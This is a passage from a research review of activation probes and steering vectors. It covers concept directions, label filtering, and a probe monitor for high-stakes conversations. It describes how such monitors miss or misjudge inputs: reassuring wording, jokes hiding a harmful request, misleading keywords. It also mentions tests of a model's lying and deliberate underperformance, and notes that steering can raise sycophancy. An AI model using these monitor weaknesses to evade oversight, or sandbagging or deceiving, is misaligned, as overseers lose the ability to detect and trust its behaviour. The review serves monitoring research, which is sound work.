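A probe can look accurate because its test examples are as typical as its training examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined this in ResNet50, a widely used image network, with directions for 148 concepts such as "horse", "car" and "building". They computed each direction from 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, using methods that included the difference of means, then tested the directions on new images.

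Most photographs of horses show them on grass, so a direction for "horse" could partly be a direction for pasture. To test this, the team replaced the background of each test image with a random scene that did not contain the concept. The difference of means classified 80.4% of the ordinary images correctly and 53.5% of the altered ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Some of the drop may come from the oddness of pictures with objects pasted into random scenes. But a probe trained to respond only to the part of the image containing the object fell much less, from 63.3% to 59.0%. In another experiment, which used no artificial images, the team trained a second probe to recognise images that an ordinary probe had wrongly classified as containing a concept. The second probe was trained without any real examples of the concept, yet it was right 74% of the time on ordinary test images, compared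 with 81% for a standard probe.

More data helped most of the other probes but not the difference of means, and the formula shows why. Suppose that a background feature appears in a share p⁺ of the positive examples and p⁻ of the negative ones, and that it changes the activations by u. Its contribution to the direction is

$$(p^+ - p^-)\,u$$

which does not depend on the number of examples. If 90% of horse images and 10% of the others show pasture, the contribution is 0.8u with a hundred images and still 0.8u with a million. A filter that removed the unusual horses would raise it to 0.9u. Collecting horse images so that only half of them showed pasture would lower it to 0.4u. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues make the same point about averaging: one counterexample in a hundred hardly changes the result, whereas a trained classifier can adjust to it. Averages resist label noise for the same reason,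 so a method that tolerates a few wrong labels will also tend to ignore a few informative exceptions.

These were object concepts in an image network, and language models may behave differently. But a wisdom direction could easily pick up a style that often accompanies wise responses, such as a calm and solemn tone. The equivalent of changing the background would be to rewrite wise responses bluntly and foolish ones solemnly, keeping the advice the same. If the direction then performed no better than chance, it would mostly have been detecting the style.

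### Noise, data size and the test set

Three conditions explain much of the difference between these results. One is how many of the discarded labels are wrong. Hase and colleagues tested this with probes on science questions, adding label errors to hard questions at twice the rate of easy ones. Training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. With cleaner labels, it had no such advantage. Screening crowdworkers, as was done for the offensive tweets, also makes the remaining disagreement less likely to be error. A judge scoring wisdom might well mislabel 20% of middling responses, which is a further reason to have people rate a sample.

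Swayamdipta and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, several thousand examples, performed at chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough for training to succeed. A difference of means can't fail in this way, because it involves no training, but a small set of weak examples would still give a short vector with a large random error. Clear examples are therefore most valuable when a team has few responses, and a team with thousands can usually add less obvious ones without much harm.

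The third condition is whether the test includes disputed items. In 2020, most entries in OffensEval, a competition to detect offensive tweets, scored above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues had five people relabel 1,173 of the English test tweets. All five agreed on 76% of the tweets, and they split three to two on only 10%. The entries averaged 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on the three-to-two ones. This resembles the spectrum bias of medical tests, except that nobody deliberately chose clear cases. Disputed tweets are uncommon in an ordinary sample, so a team that wants to measure performance on them has to collect extra ones.

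A test made up only of difficult items has the opposite fault. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test sets with each of 18 language models, removing the items that simple classifiers could answer from the model's representations. Filtering with stronger models left items on which human annotators had agreed less. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on a test where most had scored between 80% and 90%, and the ranking of the models became unstable. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were truly difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

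When people disagree about an item, a single correct label is a poor standard. One proposal is to collect more annotations and test whether a model can predict how people's answers divide. A similar test could work for a wisdom direction. If seven of ten readers consider a response wise, its activations should lie further along the direction than those of a response that only three consider wise. The clear cases would still need a separate score, because a direction that ranked disputed responses well but missed obvious wisdom would be of little use as a monitor.

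## A monitor for high-stakes conversations built from clear cases

A monitor has to score whatever users send, so training only on clear-cut examples could do more harm in monitoring than in steering. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a monitor almost entirely on such examples and described their filtering in detail.

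The team wanted to flag conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. High stakes are a property of the situation rather than a trait of the model, but the probe, like a trait direction, is learned from activations on two contrasting sets of texts. The probe reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 31 of 80. The model already computes these when it answers the user, so the probe needs about a million times less computation than a second language model that reads the conversation.

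### Choosing the examples

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the training data. It first wrote pairs of situations on the same topic. In one situation, for example, a teacher's class finds dead fish on a beach and traces them to a chemical plant's illegal dumping, and in the other, a class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, varying the language, length, tone and format. A probe trained on messages in one tone or language did well on the others, so the monitor doesn't seem to depend on tone or language.

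GPT-4o also scored each message's stakes, and its own confidence in that score, from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues discarded messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. This combines an extremity filter with a confidence filter, so it would remove a message with stakes of 9 and confidence of 7. About 8,000 messages remained, but they do not report how many they discarded.

The paper prints two of the discarded messages. One came from a high-stakes situation and argues that "disclosing the error safeguards our integrity", but never explains the error, which could be a wrong drug dose or a misprinted menu. Discarding it seems right, because the text doesn't show what was at stake. The other came from a low-stakes situation and describes journalists carefully checking claims about an organic farming scheme, partly to protect their credibility. That message is clear enough, but its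 subject is only moderately important. The filter removes both kinds, although only the first is a poor example.

The team also filtered by vocabulary. GPT-4o's early attempts relied on words that gave away the stakes, such as "minor" and "trivial", so the team trained a classifier on word counts and removed the messages with the most revealing words. The two filters may work against each other, because a message with explicit stakes is likely to get an extreme score and pass the first filter, but is also more likely to contain a word that the second filter targets.

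For testing, the team took conversations from six outside datasets, had GPT-4o score them in the same way, and again discarded those in the middle, with stakes of 4 to 7. They then balanced each set so that half of its conversations were high-stakes. The appendix gives the confidence cut-off for these sets as 6 in one place and 8 in another, so the test conversations may be slightly less clear-cut than the training messages.

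### Results on clear cases

The team's main measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Sadeghi and Becker also used in their tests of probes. It is the chance that a random high-stakes conversation scores higher than a random low-stakes one, and guessing gives 0.5. If two high-stakes conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and two low-stakes ones score 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four high-stakes/low-stakes pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75.

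AUROC doesn't depend on where a team sets the alarm threshold. To see how a monitor performs with a tolerable number of false alarms, researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 1% of low-stakes conversations, then measure the share of high-stakes conversations it catches. This share is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. It averaged 0.916 across the six outside datasets, about the same as the scores of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

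The fall from 0.99 to 0.916 matters more than it appears to. Suppose that the scores of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations follow bell curves of equal spread, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share caught at 1\% false positives} = \Phi(d - 2.33)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With an AUROC of 0.99, the monitor catches 83% of high-stakes conversations. With 0.916, it catches 35%, not far from the 43% that the team measured.

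Moving to a new dataset can by itself cause a drop of this size, so the drop is not evidence against the filter. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports results for probes on 29 collections of prompts. The probes scored 0.998 on prompts from collections they had trained on. When the researchers held out each collection in turn and tested on it, the best type of probe averaged 0.918.

A few examples from the new setting recover much of the loss. In a summary of their work, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97, better than prompting Llama 3.3 70B for the same task. These examples had also passed the filter, so the probe was learning from clear cases in the new setting, and the gain may not extend to unclear ones.

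### Do people share GPT-4o's verdicts?

GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training messages, and it also labelled the test sets. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have learned criteria for high stakes that are particular to GPT-4o. To check, team members scored about 20 conversations from each test set, with two people scoring each one. The table shows how often they agreed after reducing their scores to high or low.

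| Test set | Contents | Two people agreed | A person agreed with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats, many with harmful requests | 80% | 89% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 85% | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 78% | 84% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 79% | 87% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 85% | 92% |
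| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 58% | 75% |
| Overall | | 78% | 87% |

McKenzie and colleagues use this pattern to defend their labels, since people agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other. Simple arithmetic supports them. If GPT-4o's label were always correct and each person independently got 87% of conversations right, two people would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

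$$0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$$

The observed figure was 78%. GPT-4o's labels therefore look like a reasonable estimate of what the team's members would agree on, at least for conversations where GPT-4o was confident. The raters saw only conversations that had passed the filter, so they would presumably have agreed less on the ambiguous ones it removed.

The Aya prompts are harder to defend. Two people agreed on 58% of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although with so few prompts the margin of error is about 21 points. Many require cultural knowledge, such as one that asks for a funny story about sati, the historical practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. Yet the probe's AUROC on this set was 0.90, higher than any language model the team tested except Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose activations it reads. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models may interpret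 "high stakes" differently on these prompts. The probe's high AUROC may thus mean that Llama and GPT-4o happen to agree on which prompts are high-stakes, even though people do not.

They also argue that GPT-4o's stakes labels track some dangerous behaviour. They compared the labels with measures of deception by Llama 3.3 70B and found a clear positive relationship in tests of lying and of deliberate underperformance. Two other datasets showed no clear relationship, and a fifth, where the model had to admit possible rule violations to an auditor, showed a negative one. They call these results unclear, so the comparison with human raters is stronger support for the labels.

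### Signs that the probe relies on typical wording

A word-count classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, though it is unclear from the appendix whether this was measured before or after the team removed the most revealing messages. "Crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" were among the words that best predicted high stakes, while "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

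Some of these words can mislead the probe. The team wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand, including one from a user who had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and wondered whether this was wrong. The probe classified this prompt as high-stakes until the team deleted "emergency". Reassuring language could cause the opposite mistake, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". Serious requests also sometimes scored lower when they were accompanied by jokes or harmless requests, as when a prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people there. These mistakes resemble the way a direction for "horse" can depend on pasture.

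Still, the probe does more than count words. A word-count classifier trained on the same messages did far worse on the outside datasets.

McKenzie and colleagues never trained a probe on unfiltered messages, so their results can't show whether the extremity filter made the mistakes worse. The filter may have contributed, because messages that announce their stakes are the most likely to get extreme scores. But GPT-4o relied on telltale words when it wrote the messages, before any filtering, so a probe trained on all of them might also react to "emergency".

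The missing experiment would train one probe on all the messages, one on the filtered messages, and one on a random selection of the same size as the filtered set. Even the discarded messages have a provisional label, because GPT-4o wrote every message for a situation that was meant to be high-stakes or low-stakes. If only the filtered probe reacted to the emergency exit, the filter would be responsible. The experiment would take little compute, since training a probe on stored activations took at most two hours on a single graphics processor.

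*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) provides some evidence on the word filter. Checkervarty trained probes on 43 collections that included examples written to fool earlier probes. Removing the examples that were easiest for a word-count classifier changed AUROC by only 0.0001 on average. Either the removal doesn't make a probe less dependent on wording, or the test sets contain too few conversations like the one about the emergency exit to show a difference.

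### The conversations that nobody tested

The published results measure how well the probe separates conversations with stakes of 1 to 3 from those with stakes of 8 to 10. A deployed monitor will also have to handle conversations in between, and testing without them risks spectrum bias, which makes medical tests look too accurate.

A simple model gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. Suppose that stakes are spread evenly from 1 to 10, and that the probe's reading is the stakes score plus a random error, just large enough to produce the AUROC of 0.916 on clear cases. The results would then be:

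| Conversations compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stakes of 1–3 against 8–10 | 0.92 |
| Stakes of 1–5 against 6–10 | 0.83 |
| Stakes of 4–5 against 6–7 | 0.66 |

The real figures could be better or worse. Ordinary traffic is probably mostly low-stakes, and a probe trained without middling examples could make larger errors on them.

Conversations with middling stakes, which the published test left out, can produce a lot of alarms, even if a mistake on any one of them, say with stakes of 5, does little harm. Suppose that out of 10,000 conversations, 100 are clearly high-stakes, 8,900 are clearly low-stakes and 1,000 are in between. With the threshold used in the test, the monitor catches 43% of the high-stakes conversations and flags 1% of the low-stakes ones. If its scores for the middling conversations have the same spread as those for the other two groups and are centred halfway between them,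 it will flag about 105 middling conversations, more than the 43 high-stakes or 89 low-stakes ones it flags.

In ToolACE, the stakes often depend on where the model is deployed. Looking up a stock price is usually routine, but it becomes high-stakes when a financial company relies on the answer for trading. The probe missed many such cases, even though GPT-4o had been confident enough about them that they passed the filter. Subtler cases would presumably be harder for the probe. But its training data also contained no tool use, which could also explain the misses.

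A team could test the probe on unclear cases by having several people score the discarded conversations and checking whether the probe's readings rise with the average score.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

McKenzie and colleagues recommend using the probe as a low-compute first stage that reads everything and passes some conversations to a stronger monitor. They concede that its performance at a 1% false-positive rate is too low for a system whose alarms directly affect users. A false alarm in the first stage only uses some extra computation, so they consider false-positive rates of 20 to 40% acceptable there, and the probe catches many more high-stakes conversations at those rates.

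They tested a version of this in which the second monitor, a language model, scores only the conversations whose probe scores are most uncertain. The system ranks all conversations by probe score and picks a fixed share nearest the median. For these, the system averages the two scores. The remaining conversations keep the probe's score.

When the second monitor was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending it 40% of the conversations gave the same AUROC as sending it all of them. Adding even a language model that was worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. Combining the probe with the best second monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, was no more accurate than using that monitor alone, but it came close to the same performance with a fraction of the compute.

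Passing conversations with middling scores to a stronger model works well for ambiguous conversations if the probe gives them middling scores. It fails when the probe gives a conversation a confident but wrong score. If filtering had narrowed the probe so that it ignored understated danger, it might give a calm message about a serious overdose a very low score, and the stronger model would never receive it. The test sets can't show how common such cases are, because they contained only conversations that GPT-4o rated as clear. The conversations passed on were therefore clear ones that the probe was uncertain about.

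Selecting the conversations that score nearest the median also depends on the balanced test sets. When half the conversations are high-stakes, the median lies between the two groups, where mistakes are most likely, but when only 1% are high-stakes, the median conversation is an ordinary low-stakes one. Suppose the first monitor catches 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. Under the bell-curve model, passing on the 10% of conversations nearest the median would then send the second monitor only about 1% of the high-stakes ones, compared with about 80% if the 10% with the highest scores were passed on instead. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend selecting around the median in a real deployment.

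### Later work with the same data

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on the same synthetic messages using a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the probes on held-out messages and on the filtered Anthropic conversations.

| Method | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, Anthropic | Caught at 1% false positives, synthetic | Caught at 1% false positives, Anthropic |
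|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 0.996 | 0.755 | 94% | 7% |
| Logistic regression on all tokens | 0.993 | 0.774 | 86% | 5% |
| Difference of means on all tokens | 0.962 | 0.737 | 40% | 2% |

The original attention probe had reached about 0.95 on the Anthropic conversations. Bajwa and Poesio think the gap is most likely due to their smaller model. That may not fully explain it, because McKenzie and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B, and its average over the six outside sets was 0.887, only 0.029 below the large model's. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training messages, but Checkervarty's probes, which read a model with 27 billion parameters, averaged 0.97 on the same conversations after training on just 590 generated examples. Whatever the cause, a probe can be nearly perfect on clear synthetic messages and almost useless as a strict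 monitor of real conversations, even clear-cut ones.

Bajwa and Poesio also used the high-stakes direction for steering, scaling it so that a strength of 1 moved the average low-stakes activation to the high-stakes average. At a strength of 2, the difference-of-means direction raised a judge's rating of how seriously the model treated synthetic low-stakes messages from 4.1 to 7.5 out of 10. On the Anthropic conversations, the rating rose only from 1.7 to 2.4, and the replies became much less coherent. Steering did change the model's answers when it was asked whether a conversation was high-stakes, so it altered the model's assessment of the real conversations without making it treat them much more seriously.

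Checkervarty's main experiments suggest that narrowing may be a smaller problem for high stakes than for other concepts. Four language models wrote several kinds of training conversations. For high stakes, these were open-ended chats, medical documents, doctor-patient conversations, and tool use. Checkervarty then trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others.

| What the probe detects | AUROC on other kinds, generated | AUROC on other kinds, from existing datasets |
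|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Replies that harm a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

If a filter removed every medical document from the high-stakes data, a probe trained on the other kinds would still recognise most medical emergencies. A probe trained without one kind of failure to follow instructions would be worse at recognising the missing kind. But these kinds differ in setting rather than clarity. The high-stakes conversations from existing datasets came from four of the filtered test sets, with stakes of at most 3 or at least 8, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on obvious danger in one setting can recognise subtle danger in another.

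The same experiments make angles harder to use as a measure of narrowing. When Checkervarty computed a separate difference of means for each kind, the directions were nearly at right angles to each other, for high stakes as much as for the other concepts. Yet with generated high-stakes conversations, the direction from one kind separated the examples of another with an AUROC of 0.95.

Suppose that positive and negative examples differ by (10, 1) for one kind of example and by (1, 10) for another. The cosine between these differences is 0.2, but the second kind's positive examples lie about two units further along the first kind's direction than its negative ones. If individual examples vary by 0.7 units along that direction, AUROC is 0.98. A filter that turns a trait direction by 40 degrees may therefore harm detection little if examples vary little along the new direction, and a lot if they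 vary widely.

The conversations from existing datasets apparently varied more. Among these, a difference of means computed from one kind of conversation had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.63 on the other kinds, for all three concepts, while a trained probe for high stakes reached 0.87. Most trait directions are differences of means, so they may be more vulnerable than trained probes to a missing kind of example.

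Checkervarty does not describe any extremity filter on the generated training conversations, so these probes are the nearest thing to an unfiltered version of the high-stakes probe. With 590 examples and a prompt that described the test conversations, they averaged 0.93 to 0.95 over four of the test sets, depending on which model wrote the examples. With a general prompt, they averaged 0.84 to 0.90. A probe can evidently do well without the filter, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show what the filter contributed. With only 80 examples, the probes were within a few hundredths of their best performance. McKenzie and colleagues had about 8,000, so they could probably have included some less clear ones without losing much performance.

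The filter also didn't guarantee correct labels. Claude Opus 5 reviewed disputed conversations from the filtered ToolACE set for Checkervarty and rejected about a fifth of their labels. GPT-4o had been confident about those labels, so either it was sometimes wrong despite its confidence or the two models differ on what counts as high stakes.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The person at the emergency exit is one example of a larger problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how often probes for harmful requests flag harmless prompts that contain alarming language. The study used different data from the high-stakes work, and its training set deliberately included many such prompts. For example, it included "How can I kill a Python process?" as a safe prompt and "How can I kill a person?" as an unsafe one.

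Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four language models and tested the probes on prompts from other sources. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. They also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

AUROC depended heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. With the same toxic prompts as positive examples, it was between 0.94 and 1.00 against ordinary instructions and between 0.67 and 0.84 against the alarming but harmless prompts. A team that tested only against obviously harmless prompts would have concluded that its monitor was nearly perfect. The high-stakes test sets may have hidden some false alarms in the same way, since a judge could easily give a harmless message about an emergency exit a middling score, which would exclude it from the test.

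Even with difficult harmless prompts in their training data, the probes still did much better on new examples from the training source, where AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93, than on alarming prompts that other people had written by a different method. Keeping the unclear cases in the middle of a dataset may likewise help mainly with the kinds of unclear cases it contains.

Thresholds did not transfer to other datasets either. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts from the training source, but it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts from elsewhere. A team deploying a high-stakes monitor would therefore need to set its threshold on a sample of its own traffic, including the conversations that a judge would score from 4 to 7.

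## Steering many behaviours: does a starker contrast help?

An extremity filter makes the contrast between positive and negative examples starker. If starker contrasts improved steering, that would be a reason to use the filter even if it reduced coverage. Two studies from 2025 tested whether contrast was linked to steering success across dozens of behaviours. One found a clear link and the other found none, largely because they measured contrast differently.

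### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, computed directions for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including formatting habits such as double spacing, personality traits, stock characters such as a pirate, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each, they wrote five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. The direction was the difference of means at layer 15. They don't mention filtering examples by score, so weak ones presumably stayed in.

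GPT-4.1 scored each steered response from 0 to 100 on trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question. Trait scores rose with steering strength at first, then fell as the responses broke down.

The separation between the positive and negative sets did not predict the average trait score after steering (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). With only 50 behaviours, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result rules out a strong link but not a modest one. Bas and Novak describe the separation as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, so it is unclear which they used.

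They measured success by the trait score after steering, not the increase over the unsteered score, which could have hidden a benefit. By that measure, raising a model's agreeableness from 85 to 90 is a greater success than raising its piracy from 0 to 70. They also don't mention rescaling the vectors to equal length. A vector twice as long reaches its best trait score at half the strength, so at any given strength it is more likely to have passed its peak. Starker contrasts would then look worse, but tuning the strength for each vector would remove this disadvantage.

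A more basic limit is that the study compared different behaviours. Behaviours with starker contrasts may not be the easiest to steer, yet sharpening the contrast for a particular behaviour may still make it easier to steer. Testing an extremity filter would require several directions for the same behaviour, each built with a different cut-off.

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples. As the sets grew, the gap between the two averages shrank, but steering improved and the model tolerated stronger steering. They concluded that teams should collect more examples rather than look for the most distinct pairs. Their figure shows this trend for only one behaviour, a vegan persona.

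The shrinking gap may simply reflect chance error averaging out. Suppose that each pair of examples differs by the true direction v plus random noise with an average squared length of s². The average of n such differences then has an expected squared length of

$$|v|^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If the true direction v has length 1 and s² is 10, ten pairs give a vector about 1.41 long, with a cosine of 0.71 to v. A hundred pairs give one about 1.05 long, with a cosine of 0.95. Both push the model equally far along v, but the vector from ten pairs also pushes it that far at right angles to v, which can damage the text without adding any of the trait. On this account, the gap shrank because the estimate improved, not because the examples became less distinct. The experiment therefore supports using more examples, but it is weak evidence against using stark ones.

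### Pairs that point the same way

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked why some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. The study used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, from a set about short-sightedness, someone offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The positive example ends with the letter of the impatient answer, and the negative example with the letter of the patient one. Subtracting their activations gives one difference vector per question, and the steering direction is the average of 250 such vectors.

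Braun tested each direction on 500 new questions by measuring how far it shifted the model's preference between the two answers. The preference moved the wrong way on roughly a third of the questions, though this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

Steering was stronger and had fewer reversals when the 250 difference vectors pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine between each pair's difference δᵢ and their average v:

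$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\delta_i, v)$$

Steering also worked better when positive and negative activations overlapped less along the direction, as measured by d′, the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread within each set.

Vector length may explain part of the link with agreement. If the differences all have the same length, v's length is that shared length times the agreement, so more consistent pairs give a longer vector, which pushes harder at the same strength. The link with reversals is better evidence, because lengthening a vector should not by itself change which way it pushes.

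The two studies are compatible because a large average gap need not be consistent across examples. Suppose the averages for sarcasm lie 10 units apart and individual examples vary by 10 units, while the averages for brevity lie 4 units apart and examples vary by only 1. Sarcasm has the larger gap, but its d′ is 1 compared with 4 for brevity, so it scores higher on Bas and Novak's measure and lower on Braun's. The studies also measured different outcomes. Braun's was a preference between two letters, which can keep growing at steering strengths where written answers would start to ramble.

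Agreement also affects how many examples a team needs. For most of Braun's datasets, a direction computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500, and directions for the most steerable behaviours stabilised with the fewest pairs. Jeong and colleagues' minimum of ten pairs per trait may therefore be too low for a trait with varied examples. However, they averaged activations over whole responses, which may be less noisy than using the activation at a single letter.

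### Higher agreement with lower coverage

Even if consistent examples steer better, filtering for consistency risks keeping only one kind of example, since that is the simplest way to make them consistent.

The three kinds of wise response from the earlier example show how this happens. Suppose that the difference vectors are equally long, and that two of them have an average cosine of a = 0.5 if they come from the same kind of response and b = 0.1 if they come from different kinds. When the kinds have shares wⱼ, the average cosine between examples of kind k and the trait direction is

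$$\frac{b + (a-b)\,w_k}{\sqrt{\,b + (a-b)\sum_j w_j^2\,}}$$

The table uses the shares from before and after the filter that kept scores above 80, and adds a set of only aphorisms.

| Positive examples | Agreement in the set | Cosine for aphorisms | Cosine for practical advice | Cosine for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Scores above 80 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
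| Aphorisms only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The direction from the aphorisms has little to do with practical advice or restraint, even though agreement rises at each step and the aphorisms score highest on Braun's measure. That measure was informative in Braun's work because it compared whole datasets, and nobody had selected the pairs for consistency.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) shows the same problem with a filter that selected finished steering vectors rather than examples. One criterion was how consistently each vector steered. When the researchers applied the filter to randomly chosen vectors, those that passed beat the ordinary difference of means in five of the seven comparisons where any passed. The researchers attribute part of their method's score to this effect, because any vector that passes a consistency test will look fairly consistent. A team that filters its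 examples should likewise measure agreement on all of them, including the discarded ones, and separately for each kind.

For steering, the change in direction may matter less than the table suggests. Braun built seven directions for each behaviour using different prompts, some with instructions or worked examples. The directions steered about equally well on average, though the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. In the earlier wisdom example, filtering turned the direction by at most 40 degrees, a cosine of 0.77, well within that range. But every test used the same multiple-choice format, so equal averages don't mean the directions would produce equally varied advice. Some of the differences between directions also probably came from reading activations at different points in the prompt.

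### What wrong labels do to steering

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) measured how much mislabelled examples harm steering. They took 800 pairs for each of six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, swapped the labels on a growing share of them, and steered three small models with the resulting directions.

Steering held up well until about 10 to 20% of the pairs were wrong. Swapped labels made the vector much shorter but hardly changed its direction, as the earlier calculation for random errors predicts. By that formula, swapping 30% of the labels leaves the vector at 40% of its original length. Anderson and colleagues note that this kind of error would have almost no effect on someone who can adjust the steering strength. Removing wrong labels therefore improves steering little when there are several hundred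 examples and a moderate error rate.

They also replaced some pairs with pairs for a different behaviour. This did turn the direction, and steering got worse when the two behaviours opposed each other. Related behaviours had smaller and less predictable effects. For example, they added power-seeking examples to a set about coordinating with other AIs, where the directions for the two behaviours had a cosine of 0.80. In several such cases, steering towards the original behaviour improved, perhaps because the wider range of examples generalised better. The model also moved towards the added behaviour, which is undesirable if the behaviours are separate but desirable if the added examples show a neglected form of the same trait.

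Anderson and colleagues recommend replacing the plain average with a robust one, which gives less weight to activations far from the centre of the set. The robust average undid much of the damage from random text and swapped labels. It was less reliable with related behaviours, where the team suspects it removed some good examples. It doesn't need a judge, but it too can narrow a direction, because a rare kind of wise response may lie as far from the centre as an error.

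### High scores and exaggeration

All these comparisons depend on what counts as successful steering. A judge that scores only the strength of a trait does not penalise a response for being a caricature. Bas and Novak warn that their judge's scores may have reflected how easy a trait was to detect rather than how good the steering was, which would have favoured exaggerated responses.

Their other scores suggest this is a serious problem. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received a prompt describing the behaviour. Coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. If someone asks when the last train leaves, a model steered towards veganism might reply with the case against dairy farming. A judge asked only about veganism would give that reply a high score. The averages cover all trials, probably including steering strengths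 at which responses had broken down, so well-tuned steering may do better.

Steering also worked better for some categories than others. Personality traits scored 90.8 with steering and 87.9 when the same model was prompted instead, while public figures scored 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with prompting. Bas and Novak infer that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as facts about Marie Curie's life. Their ranking of categories is not entirely stable, because they also report higher peak scores for stock characters than for personality traits. But if their inference is right, a wisdom direction might make a model sound calm and reflective without improving its advice, because wisdom requires knowledge as well as qualities such as calm. A judge who responds to tone would still count this as a success.

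Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their audit of 53 traits. In Qwen3 8B, the traits that steering strengthened most were exaggeration, rudeness, rigid adherence to protocol, making things up and over-involvement with a patient. In gpt-oss-20b, exaggeration again increased the most, and excessive validation and sycophancy were also in the top five. Of eight traits of primary-school teachers, steering clearly strengthened only creativity in both models and passion in one, and it hardly changed patience or gentleness.

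The scale's upper limit explains some of this. Both models were already patient, and a trait that scores 85 without steering can gain at most 15 points, while exaggeration starts low and can rise much further. The audit also had no control using random vectors of the same length. Strong steering in any direction might make a model's answers less accurate, so some of the increase in making things up could come from general damage.

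The evidence that the judge is reliable comes mostly from blatant traits. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study, as the judge. They compared its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini on responses from a third model and found similar patterns. The check covered only evil, making things up and sycophancy. On a subtler trait, the two judges' scores might differ, or both might score the exaggerated version higher.

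### When a moderate amount is best

A psychologist who had not seen the steering results judged seven of the audit's 17 clinical traits desirable and ten undesirable. Both models showed six of the desirable traits without steering, including empathy and trustworthiness. The exception was an exploratory stance, roughly a readiness to explore a patient's experience rather than give directions. The psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation.

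For a trait like this, the highest-scoring response may not be the best example. A clinician who answers every question with another question is extremely exploratory but not very helpful. Suppose such a response scores 95 and a better one, with two open questions and a suggestion, scores 60. A filter that keeps only responses scoring above 80 would keep the worse response and discard the better one.

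Weaker steering can sometimes correct for this. If activations change linearly with the score, a direction built from responses at 10 and 90 also passes through 60, and steering from 10 at a strength of 0.625 would reach it (0.625 × 80 = 50). But if the better response is good because the clinician knows when to stop asking, it differs in more than the amount of questioning, and scaling a direction built from relentless questioning won't add that judgement.

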